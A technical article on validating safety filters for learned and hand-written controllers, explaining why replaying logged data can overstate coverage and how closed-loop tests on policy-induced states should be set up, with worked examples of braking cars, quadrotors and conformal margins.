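# Closed-loop validation of safety filters on the states a policy actually visits

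## Safety filters and the two ways of testing them

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. At every control step the controller, or policy, proposes an action such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter predicts where the proposed action would lead, then passes it on, alters it, or replaces it. The action that reaches the machine is called the executed action. The policy can be a neural network that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), a hand-written control law, or a person. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, collects working examples, including a racing drone that a human pilot flies at 100 km/h inside a virtual fence and a semi-trailer truck whose main controller balances speed against passenger comfort but does not keep the truck safe by itself.

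A filter has to look ahead because a bad action rarely causes harm immediately. A drone may be flying towards an obstacle so fast that no command can prevent a crash, even though it has not hit anything yet. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, use this example to distinguish states that are not yet failures from the smaller set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. A filter tries to keep the system in a permitted region made up of states of the second kind, which the technical literature calls the safe set. Every state in this region must have at least one available action that keeps the system in the region. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes the same approach for generative AI, but most of the theory and nearly all the experiments come from robotics and control.

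Engineers like safety filters because they divide the labour. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter, one that overrides only the actions that would take the system out of the largest possible permitted region, reduces the problem of performing well while staying safe to the problem of performing well. One team can then build the filter without knowing the task, and another can train the policy without thinking about safety. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for most real robots, but the labour can still be divided this way in practice. This division also suggests a risky shortcut in testing, which is to check the filter once on recorded data and then put any policy behind it.

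### How filters decide

**Barrier functions.** A barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state $x$. The number is non-negative inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter must choose actions so that

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the system may use up at most a tenth of its remaining $h$ in one step, so it can approach the edge of the safe set only ever more slowly. With $\eta = 1$, the next state only has to be inside the safe set. Either way, if $h$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. At each step the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. For many systems this search is a small quadratic program (minimize a squared distance under linear constraints). *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) reports that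 a computer can solve this program about a thousand times a second, but notes that it assumes perfect knowledge of the state and the dynamics. Finding a valid $h$ for a complicated robot is also hard.

The margin is the usual answer to imperfect knowledge. The filter cannot see the next state, only its model's prediction $\hat{x}_{t+1}$. So Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, impose the condition on the prediction and tighten it by a margin $\rho$:

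$$h(\hat{x}_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \rho.$$

The residual is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted, here $h(x_{t+1}) - h(\hat{x}_{t+1})$. As long as the residual is no lower than $-\rho$, the true next state satisfies the original condition. Coverage is the share of steps on which the residual stays within the margin. (The distance that a margin enforces also depends on $\eta$. A system that holds its position relative to the edge satisfies the tightened condition only if $h \ge \rho/\eta$, so a small $\eta$ magnifies the margin.)

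The guarantee requires both coverage and an available action that satisfies the tightened condition. Because brakes and motors have limits, there may be no such action. In that case, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's filter relaxes the constraint as little as possible, and the guarantee does not hold for that step.

Other filters allow an action only if a backup manoeuvre could still keep the system safe afterwards. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as "brake to a standstill", and a set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one control step of the policy followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the known safe set, the filter allows the proposed action. If not, it runs the backup, which an earlier check found safe. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a robot moves through an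 unmapped building, and the filter rejects any action after which the robot could not stop within the space already known to be free.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding with two related methods, gatekeeper and Backup CBF. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the policy can run before the backup has to take over. It lets the policy act wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where shielding would intervene. Backup CBF uses the predicted backup path to write the constraints of a quadratic program. All three methods can be over-cautious because they check whether the backup would work, not whether the policy would stay safe without intervention.

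**Reachability analysis.** A third approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the permitted region in advance. It treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance and calculates, for each state, how close the system would come to failure under the best possible control. The states with a non-negative result form the largest permitted region, and the filter needs to step in only near its edge. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. For larger systems, engineers train neural networks to approximate the result, but lose the guarantee. These networks need training examples close to the edge, which are hard to find by ordinary sampling in a complicated system. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*,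 therefore compute trajectories that only just avoid a violation and concentrate the training data there. This lowered failure rates in their work on shared-control car racing.

Wabersich and colleagues ran a filter of each kind on the same simulated pendulum, with limits on its angle and speed. For six seconds the proposed action was full torque, first one way, then the other, then back. Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the filters with the largest permitted regions changed the proposed torque least. With a long planning horizon, the predictive filter, which plans a new backup at each step, changed it least of all, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the barrier filter.

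That comparison gave the filters the pendulum's equations of motion. In practice the equations are partly wrong, and the error affects every kind of filter, whether it relies on a one-step prediction, a simulated backup or a precomputed region. How far a filter can be trusted therefore depends on how wrong its model is in the states where it has to decide.

### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop validation tests a filter on a log of recorded states and actions. The engineer feeds these to the filter and checks which actions it would have blocked, which dangerous ones it would have missed, and how large the residuals were. The filter's decisions don't affect the next state, which is fixed in the log.

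In closed-loop validation, the policy, filter and system run together, on hardware or in simulation, and each decision affects the states that follow. The natural unit is the episode, one complete run from a starting state to a fixed end. A simple score for an episode is the lowest value that $h$ reaches in it, so a single unsafe state fails the whole run, regardless of the average over its steps. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses this score to judge a filtered policy.

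The two methods score different states. The policy-induced state distribution describes how often the system visits each state when a given policy $\pi$ runs behind a given filter $\phi$. For episodes of $T$ steps it is

$$d_{\pi,\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(x_t = x \mid \pi, \phi).$$

A log samples the states visited by whoever was in control during recording, and their distribution differs from that of the states a policy visits with the filter running. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of robot policies that act on camera images and verbal instructions, explains why. The filter changes the executed action, which determines the next state, so the distribution of visited states depends on the policy, filter and environment together, and human demonstrations do not reproduce it.

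A controller and a safety filter can together produce behaviour that neither shows alone. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe controllers that bring a system to its target from any starting point. With a barrier filter added, the same system may come to rest in the wrong place or circle forever, even though it never leaves the permitted region. The controller and the filter would each have passed if tested separately.

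Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that a margin calibrated for 95% coverage covered as few as 3% of steps on some trained policies, and they conclude that a margin needs to be evaluated on the distribution that the deployed policy induces. But that distribution depends on the margin, because a wider margin makes the filter intervene earlier, which sends the system through other states with other residuals. The same problem arises for adaptive cruise control in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), even though the driving policy never changes. Once a calibrated margin alters the filter, the distribution of episodes shifts, and the calibration needs either fresh data or a separate argument that bounds the shift.

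### Why the policy ends up at the edge

When a safety filter constrains an optimizer, the states visited in deployment tend to shift from the logged states towards the edge of the permitted region. A generous margin might absorb most of a shift in no particular direction, but it is less likely to absorb this one.

Policies operate near the constraint boundary partly because the reward is often higher there. Speed limits, following distances and torque limits exist because people and machines would otherwise go past them. When the best unconstrained behaviour lies outside the permitted region, the best permitted behaviour usually lies on its boundary. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron call a step near-active when the executed action leaves less room before the constraint than the margin itself, so that a model error matters. In two of their tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah, simulated robots run forwards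 under a velocity limit, and 69% and 99% of steps were near-active. On their quadrotor tasks, where the job is to hover or follow a path, at most 3% were. On HalfCheetah, a standard learning algorithm with no filter and no penalty broke the velocity limit on 98% of steps and collected almost four times the return of the filtered policy.

The filter itself is responsible for the other part, because it removes the penalty for pressing. Without a filter, a policy that leaves too little margin sometimes crashes during training, loses reward, and learns to leave more. A filter prevents those crashes, so the policy no longer loses reward for leaving too little. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, formalize this by treating the filter as part of the environment. The reward then depends on the executed action, so a reckless proposal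 earns exactly what its corrected version earns. They prove that if the filter is perfect, a policy that is optimal behind it achieves the best return that any safe policy could. The proof does not extend to a filter whose model is wrong, although such a filter also removes the penalty.

One visible symptom is chattering, in which the filter repeatedly stops violations that the policy proposes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) subtracts a penalty from the reward for each correction, so pushing against the filter again lowers the reward. This helps with chattering but does not eliminate edge-seeking, since a policy can stay right at the limit with actions that the filter does not correct. The HalfCheetah policies with 99% near-active steps had been trained with such a penalty.

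Training will probably also lead the policy to states where the filter errs in the dangerous direction. Suppose the filter's model is too pessimistic in some states and too optimistic in others. The filter permits more where its model is too optimistic, and the policy can often collect more reward there, so training favours those states. A log collected by someone without that incentive would contain both kinds of error, and the average could look fine.

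This pattern does not always hold. The quadrotor figures show that a policy whose task keeps it well inside its limits rarely triggers the filter, so even a poor margin does little harm. How much a good open-loop score can mislead depends on what the policy is rewarded for, which the log does not record.

### A car, a wall and three metres of margin

A small example puts numbers on all this. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall. Its safety filter has one backup manoeuvre, full braking, and its model assumes that the car delivers whatever deceleration the controller requests, up to 6 m/s². A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. With $d$ for the distance to the wall, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

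$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 6}.$$

The filter adds a margin of 3 m, so it allows any action that keeps the predicted $h$ at 3 m or more (the barrier condition with $\eta = 1$ and $\rho = 3$ m). At 20 m/s the model's stopping distance is 33.3 m, so the filter intervenes 36.3 m from the wall. But the actual brakes are weaker than the modeled ones. They deliver at most 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 m to stop.

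The log comes from human drivers, who start to brake at 60 m. Suppose they brake at 4 m/s². They stop after 50 m, with 10 m to spare, and $h$ never drops below 10 m. On replay the filter has nothing to correct, and no recorded drive ends in a failure. The residuals are also zero, because the drivers commanded 4 m/s² and the car delivered it, as the model predicts. More drives like these would only make the score look more certain. A single emergency stop could have exposed the error, but the log contains none.

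A policy that is rewarded for speed and runs behind the filter holds 20 m/s until the last permitted moment, 36.3 m from the wall. The car then brakes as hard as it can. Its squared speed at the wall is $400 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 36.3 \approx 37$, so it hits at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

In the model, full braking holds $h$ constant. In reality, $h$ falls by one metre for every six metres travelled, so the 3 m margin is gone after 18 m, about halfway to the wall. If the filter checks ten times a second, its error per step is at most 0.33 m, well inside the margin, and step-by-step coverage stays at 100% until the collision. The guarantee's other condition fails, because after the first moments of braking $h$ is below 3 m and the brakes, already fully applied, cannot restore it. The small errors therefore add up, reaching 6.7 m over the whole stop, more than twice the margin.

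The accumulated error grows with the square of the speed, as $v^2/60$, so a margin of 3 m is enough up to about 13.4 m/s. A closed-loop test at 20 m/s with the true brakes therefore reveals the crash in its first episode. At 12 m/s, the same policy stops 0.6 m short of the wall. In a simulator that uses the filter's braking figure of 6 m/s², it stops 3 m short at any speed.

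## What replaying logged data can and cannot show

In the wall example, the log did not show the brake error because no driver had braked hard. Replay is still the sensible first test of a filter, since the recordings usually exist and replaying them puts nobody at risk. How much an engineer can learn from it depends on how often the states the new policy will visit appear in the log, and on how much the recorded actions varied in those states.

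### The procedure

The engineer splits the log into two parts and fits the filter's model to one of them. The model then predicts the outcome of every step in the other part, which is used for calibration. The engineer sets the margin at a high quantile of the residuals' sizes, typically the 95th percentile, so that it would have covered 95% of the recorded errors. Finally, the engineer runs the filter with this margin over the log and counts its interventions and misses.

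The split between fitting and calibration data should keep each episode whole. Steps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split by step fills the calibration part with near-copies of the fitting data and makes the residuals too small.

The residuals are more reliable than the intervention count. They describe how the machine responded to a given action in a given state, which does not depend on who chose the action. The intervention count is harder to interpret because the log is fixed. If the filter would have braked at second 12 of a recorded drive, the car behind might have had to brake too, and the log does not show what would have happened next.

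### Split conformal calibration

The 95th percentile of a finite sample does not quite guarantee 95% coverage on the next step, because the sample quantile is itself uncertain. Split conformal prediction corrects for this. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the method to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The engineer computes a score for each of $n$ calibration steps, here the size of the residual, and chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. The margin is then the $k$-th smallest score, with

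$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The proof assumes that the $n$ calibration scores and the score of the next, unseen step are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). The chance that its rank is at most $k$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

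*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that coverage depends on the scores being exchangeable, not on the predictive model being correct. A bad model just produces a wide margin. This makes the method attractive for learned models, whose errors nobody can bound by analysis.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over all steps, so a margin with 95% coverage may cover every step in the middle of the permitted region and none near the edge, as long as the edge accounts for no more than 5% of the log. It also applies to a single step, while an episode has hundreds. If an engineer wants at most a 5% chance of any miss in a 500-step episode, the usual method is a union bound, which adds up the risks of the individual steps and so allows a miss rate of 0.01% per step. At that rate, with fewer than 9,999 calibration scores, $k$ exceeds $n$ and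 the margin would have to be infinite. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron ran into this problem on all six of their quadrotor and pole-balancing tasks.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* gives an example of a margin that covers most single steps but no full episode. With 500 calibration steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin was the 451st smallest score, about 0.092 in the study's units. It covered 97% of residuals on separately collected single steps, above the 90% target. When the filter ran in closed loop for 120 episodes of 500 steps each, residuals exceeded the margin at least once in every episode.

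The cause was mundane. The filter's predictor assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in a single control step of 0.1 s, and the residual jumps to at least 0.40, more than four times the margin. About 97% of the misses happened while the car in front was speeding up or braking. The single-step test had used random actions during cruising and did not include these manoeuvres. (About 79% of the episodes still kept a safe distance, so a missed residual is not the same as an accident.)

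Here the scenario changed between calibration and deployment. A new policy breaks exchangeability even when the scenario stays the same, because it visits different states and takes different actions in them.

### What replay does well

Logs contain real sensor data, with the noise, delays, dirt and unusual objects that simulators reproduce only in part. For a filter that estimates obstacle distances from camera images, logs may be the only realistic input available before hardware testing.

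Replay is also fast and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed-loop evaluation of a driving system in the CARLA simulator takes hours per model, and that the score varies by about 5 points out of 100 between runs of the same model. Open-loop evaluation is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly reproducible. This makes replay good for regression tests. If version 2 of a filter blocks a recorded action that version 1 allowed, the cause must be in the filter, because both versions received identical inputs.

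Replaying logged data also reveals ordinary bugs. In one episode recorded by Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, a quadrotor's heading crossed from $+\pi$ to $-\pi$, which appeared in the log as a jump of 6.15 radians in one step. This single transition distorted the whole fitted model. Checking the largest residuals reveals such an error in minutes.

Bad replay results also deserve more weight than good ones, which are harder to interpret. If the residuals exceed the margin on ordinary recorded drives, or the filter would have overridden careful drivers every few seconds, the filter needs work and closed-loop testing can wait.

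### From errors in the log to errors under the policy

A clean log does limit the error rate under a new policy, provided that it covers the states and actions that the policy will produce. Count a step as an error when its residual exceeds the margin, and let $e(x,u)$ be the probability of an error when the machine executes action $u$ in state $x$. As long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same, this probability is the same in the log and in deployment. The two differ in how often each pair $(x,u)$ occurs. Let $\mu(x,u)$ be its share of the logged steps and $d(x,u)$ its share of the steps when the new policy runs behind the filter. The error rates are

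$$\varepsilon_{\text{log}} = \sum_{x,u} \mu(x,u)\,e(x,u), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{policy}} = \sum_{x,u} d(x,u)\,e(x,u).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by $\mu(x,u)$ gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{policy}} = \sum_{x,u} \frac{d(x,u)}{\mu(x,u)}\,\mu(x,u)\,e(x,u) \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon_{\text{log}}, \qquad C = \max_{x,u} \frac{d(x,u)}{\mu(x,u)}.$$

In offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from a fixed log, the factor $C$ is called the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the same maximum, taken over every stage of an episode, and credits it to Munos (2003) and to Chen and Jiang (2019). It is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a value near 1 means the data resemble what the target policy would have produced.

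If the policy visits states that the log never does, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from the data, because in offline learning the target is the unknown optimal policy. In filter validation the policy is known, but the states it visits are not. Finding them to calculate $C$ means running the policy and filter together, which is already much of the closed-loop test that the bound was supposed to replace.

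The bound is pessimistic when errors are spread evenly over the states, because the two error rates are then equal, however large $C$ is. The bound is exact when every error occurs where the ratio is largest. Edge-seeking moves a filtered policy towards this worst case, because logs of careful operation contain few states near the limit, which makes the ratio large there.

**Ten steps near the edge.** Take a log of 100,000 steps in which 1 step in 10,000 lies near the edge of the permitted region. That leaves ten steps there. Suppose all ten are free of errors. If the true error rate near the edge is $p$ and the steps are independent, the probability of ten clean steps is $(1-p)^{10}$. It falls to 5% at

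$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26,$$

so the 95% upper bound on the error rate near the edge is about 26%. If the policy spends half its time there, errors on 13% of all its steps are compatible with a spotless log.

If all 100,000 steps are clean, the same calculation gives a much lower upper bound of 0.003% for the log as a whole. But the policy visits the edge 5,000 times as often as the log does (0.5 divided by 0.0001), so the bound has to be multiplied by 5,000 to apply to the policy. The result is 15%, close to the figure from counting the ten steps directly.

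The 26% upper bound assumes that the ten steps are independent, which is generous because at ten steps per second they could all come from one second of one manoeuvre. If they count as a single observation, the bound rises to 95%. Showing that errors at the edge add less than one percentage point to the policy's error rate would take about 150 independent error-free steps there, or 1.5 million logged steps if the log keeps reaching the edge equally often. It would usually be easier to record near the edge on purpose.

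Another kind of bound subtracts a penalty from the coverage instead of multiplying the error rate. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* proves that coverage drops by at most $\epsilon$ if the score distributions in calibration and deployment differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) likewise subtracts a slack term. Such a bound still holds where the log has no data, but it is weak. If a policy spends half its time in states that are almost absent from the log, $\epsilon$ can be close to 0.5, and a 95% margin then guarantees only about 45% coverage. The cruise-control study assumes a limit on $\epsilon$ and does not estimate it, which is understandable because estimating it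 also requires deployment data.

### Why reweighting does not fill the gap

If the log visits the right states too rarely, one option is to give those steps more weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard identity for this, in which the expected loss of a new policy $\pi$ equals the expected value, under the old policy $\pi_0$, of the loss multiplied by $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$. An action that the new policy takes three times as often gets three times the weight.

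This works well in the setting the identity was written for, where a system answers a prompt, such as a medical question, and the prompts come from the same distribution whichever policy answers them. The engineer can then compute the ratio exactly from the probability of each answer under the two policies. In a control loop, each action also changes the next state, so the weights have to account for the states as well. Multiplying the action ratios along an episode does this in principle. But if each of 100 recorded actions is 10% more likely under the new policy, the episode gets a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a handful of episodes dominate the estimate. Many controllers are also deterministic. When such a controller chooses from a continuous range of torques, its choice almost never equals the recorded action, which leaves nothing to reweight.

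Reweighting fails completely in a region where the log has no steps. The weighted sum has no term for that region, so the estimate is the same as if the error rate there were zero. Having ten steps, as in the example above, is only slightly better, because half of the estimate would depend on them.

Prinster and colleagues cap extreme ratios. They use data from the old, safe policy to find how large a ratio the user's risk tolerance permits, then deploy a policy that stays within that cap. As the cap rises, this policy goes from behaving almost like the old policy to behaving almost like the new one. This is a sensible way to change a policy gradually, but it does not validate the policy the engineer wanted to deploy, because the capped policy is a different one. Prinster and colleagues also warn against estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the most aggressive one that looks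 safe, because this selects for estimates that happen to be too low.

### A calibrated margin that makes a safe system unsafe

So far the worst case has been a margin that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an example in which the calibrated margin itself causes the failure. The state $x$ is a single number and the permitted region is $x \ge 0$, so the barrier function is $h(x) = x$. Each episode starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and lasts 2 seconds. The filter's model and the true system are

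$$\text{model: } \dot{x} = u, \qquad \text{truth: } \dot{x} = -(1+x)\,u.$$

The model has the direction of the action's effect wrong. A positive $u$ moves the modelled state away from the edge but moves the true state towards it.

The logging policy always applies $u = -0.3$. The true state then follows $\dot{x} = 0.3\,(1+x)$, so it grows and moves away from the edge. Every recorded episode is safe.

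**Calibration.** At each moment the model's error is the difference between the true and predicted velocity, $(2+x)\cdot 0.3$. Because $x$ grows, the largest error in an episode comes at the end. For a start at $x_0$ this gives the score

$$s = 0.3\,\bigl(1 + (1+x_0)\,e^{0.6}\bigr),$$

which ranges from 0.85 to 1.39. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the margin $r$ is the 90th percentile, which belongs to $x_0 = 0.9$ and comes to about 1.34. This is a margin for whole episodes, and the example uses the exact quantile, so neither the single-step problem nor a small sample can explain what follows.

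**Deployment.** The filter now requires that the modelled velocity be at least $r - \gamma x$, with $\gamma = 0.5$ setting how fast the state may approach the edge. In the model the velocity is just $u$, so the condition reads

$$u \ge 1.34 - 0.5\,x.$$

The proposed action is still $-0.3$, which violates the condition for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The filter replaces it with $1.34 - 0.5x$, which lies between 0.84 and 1.34. In the model, this action pushes the state strongly away from the edge, but in the true system it gives $\dot{x} = -(1+x)(1.34 - 0.5x)$, which drives the state straight out of the permitted region. Even an episode that starts at $x = 1$, as far from the edge as possible, leaves after about 0.63 seconds. Calibration therefore raises the probability of an unsafe episode from zero to one.

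Coverage falls from 90% to zero at the same time. The new actions are larger and have the opposite sign, so the model's error is at least 2.5 from the start, well above every score in the calibration set. Without a margin, the filter would have required only $u \ge -0.5x$. Its actions would never have been positive inside the permitted region, and the system would have stayed safe.

This log does contain a warning sign, because the margin is more than four times as large as the recorded action, which should make anyone doubt the model. The example proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does. The consequences were milder in the paper's simulations. A margin calibrated only once still worked on an inverted pendulum. In a maze with 17 obstacles, it covered 67% of episodes, short of the 90% target, but every run stayed safe.

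### Why coverage collapsed on trained policies

The next case came without a warning in the log. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron calibrated their margins to 95% coverage on data from a collection policy, and fresh episodes of that same policy confirmed it, with 94% to 96%. They then scored the same models and margins on recorded episodes of policies that reinforcement learning had produced:

| Task | Median coverage | Lowest coverage |
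|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% |
| Quadrotor 2D, path following | 54% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% |
| Quadrotor 3D, path following | 31% | 15% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | below 1% |

Coverage fell as the trained policy's actions moved away from what the collection policy would have done in the same states. Across the policies for each task, the rank correlation between this deviation and coverage was −0.90 for 2D hovering and −0.80 for 3D hovering. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the policy with the larger deviation always had the lower coverage.)

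The way the data was collected explains this. The collection policy was a trained controller with a little random noise added to its actions, as is common. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions, so only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. Control engineers call this weak excitation, and it prevents a fitting procedure from estimating the actions' effects.

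For example, suppose the true dynamics are $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t$ and the controller always applies $u_t = -x_t$. Every recorded step then satisfies $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$. The model $x_{t+1} = 0.3\,x_t - 0.2\,u_t$ also predicts $0.5\,x_t$ whenever $u_t = -x_t$, so it fits the log perfectly, and no amount of data from this controller can distinguish it from the true dynamics. With a little noise in the actions, distinguishing them is possible but takes a lot of data. The model also has the wrong sign for the effect of the action. If another policy applies $u_t = +x_t$, the true next state is $1.5\,x_t$, but the model predicts $0.1\,x_t$.

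The same thing happened with the 3D quadrotor. The model's estimates of how strongly each of the four motors affects vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The fourth estimate had the wrong sign, so in the model more thrust from that motor pushed the quadrotor down. The four errors cancelled well enough near the collection policy's actions for coverage to stay close to its target. But a filter that replaces one action with another needs a model that correctly predicts the effects of different actions.

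When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron refitted the models with fifteen times as much noise, coverage on the quadrotors mostly recovered, which supports their diagnosis of weak excitation. Median coverage on the two running robots stayed at 64% and 53%, so weak excitation is probably not the only cause there. They suspect the model cannot represent the contact between feet and ground.

Low coverage did little harm on the quadrotors, which seldom came near their limits, but it mattered a great deal on the running robots, even with the better models. With the margin fixed at its calibrated value, the policies broke the velocity limit on 32% of steps on Walker and 72% on HalfCheetah. When the margin adapted to the observed residuals during training, they broke it on 2.4% of steps on Walker and almost none on HalfCheetah. These results come from simulation and one type of learned model, but weak excitation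 can affect any model fitted to data from a working controller.

Before any closed-loop run, an engineer can compute from the log the share of the action variance that the state does not explain. They can also feed the logged states to the new policy and measure how far its proposed actions lie from the recorded ones. A large distance is a good reason to distrust the margin. A small one is only mildly reassuring, because small differences in action add up over an episode and lead to states that the log does not contain.

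### Open-loop and closed-loop scores of driving planners

Researchers in automated driving have compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for planners, which choose a car's path. The results apply to filters only by analogy, because a planner's score rewards reaching the destination, while a filter has to be correct near a limit.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners on an open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. NAVSIM checks one 4-second planned path against recorded traffic, which does not react. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator among other road users who respond to it. The overall scores on the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.90. The older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, had no significant correlation with closed-loop results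 in a separate set of seven planners.

The separate parts of the NAVSIM score correlated less strongly with the closed-loop score, at 0.83 for progress along the route and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. One reason for the weak collision correlation is that the planners' collision scores hardly differ, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100. Logs of a well-behaved system have the same weakness for testing filters, since almost everything passes and the few remaining differences carry little information.

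SafeDrive, a planner built around detailed safety checks, had the best open-loop scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It ranked third overall in open loop but fifth in closed loop, and the cause of the drop is still unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute it to penalties for overly slow driving, but this does not fit their own data well. The scoring protocol behind the eight results reports slow driving separately, and two planners with lower progress scores than SafeDrive beat it in closed loop.

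Eight planners are too few for firm conclusions. The correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9. The planners also differ in their sensors, network size and training data, and most of the closed-loop scores come from a single run. The closed-loop score mixes collisions with route completion, so open-loop collision checks could still predict collisions even if they correlate weakly with that score.

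Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo finding that, within a single family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failure rate fell together along a regular curve as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold between different families. This fits the use of replay as a regression test, where an engineer compares a filter with its previous version. It gives less support to using replay to approve a filter for a policy that behaves differently from whoever recorded the log.

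## Setting up a closed-loop test of the filter and its policy

Replay cannot show which states a new policy will reach, so the next test runs the policy, the filter and the system together. Before looking at any results, the engineer should define the unsafe event, fix the distribution of starting states and disturbances, choose the policies, freeze them and the filter, decide what to record, and reserve fresh random seeds. Otherwise, the engineer could adjust whatever was left open until the test passes.

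### The unsafe event

Each episode must either contain the unsafe event or not. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron count an episode as unsafe if any step violates a constraint that the filter protects. The result depends heavily on which constraints are included and on counting episodes instead of steps.

On the 3D quadrotor tasks, the filter protected the altitude (and, for hovering, the heading) but not the speed or the tilt. With the filter on, policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm, never violated a protected constraint during evaluation. But the quadrotors still broke some limit on 6.3% of steps while hovering and on 12.6% while following a path, about as often as with no filter. Whoever approves the whole machine needs these overall rates, because the absence of protected violations is a result about the filter alone.

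Counting unsafe steps can also hide how many episodes were unsafe, so the episode is the right unit when a single violation can cause harm. On Walker, 2.4% of steps broke the velocity limit, but about 80% of episodes contained at least one such step. On HalfCheetah, the share of steps rounds to 0.0%, yet 28% of episodes were unsafe. If each episode has 1,000 steps and 28 out of 100 episodes contain a single violation, only 0.028% of all steps are violations, which rounds to 0.0%.

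The score should come from the simulator's true state or, on hardware, from a sensor the filter doesn't use. Otherwise a faulty distance sensor corrupts the filter's decision and the test result in the same way, so the test can miss the error.

### Starting states and disturbances

A filter can keep the system safe only if the episode starts in a state from which safety is possible. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron draw each starting state from the central half of every constraint's range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues sample a state, check whether the filter can find an action it certifies as safe, and sample again if it cannot. They tested every drone policy from the same hundred starting states chosen this way.

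The second method is more precise, but it depends on the filter's model. If the model is too pessimistic, the method rejects starting states that will occur in deployment, so the number of rejections is worth logging. If the model is too optimistic, some episodes will start in states where no action can prevent failure. Those failures should count, since the filter certified the starting states.

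The test should include disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and actuator errors at roughly the frequency expected in use. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron ran 50 undisturbed episodes per policy and 20 for each of several disturbances, including a constant downward force and a bias in the actions. Random draws like these estimate how often the system fails, but they are a poor way to find the worst disturbance, which requires a deliberate search.

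### Which policies to put behind the filter

If the filter will be used with only one policy, the engineer should test it with that policy. If it is meant to work with many policies, the engineer should test it with a varied set, including at least one policy trained without the filter and one trained with the filter active.

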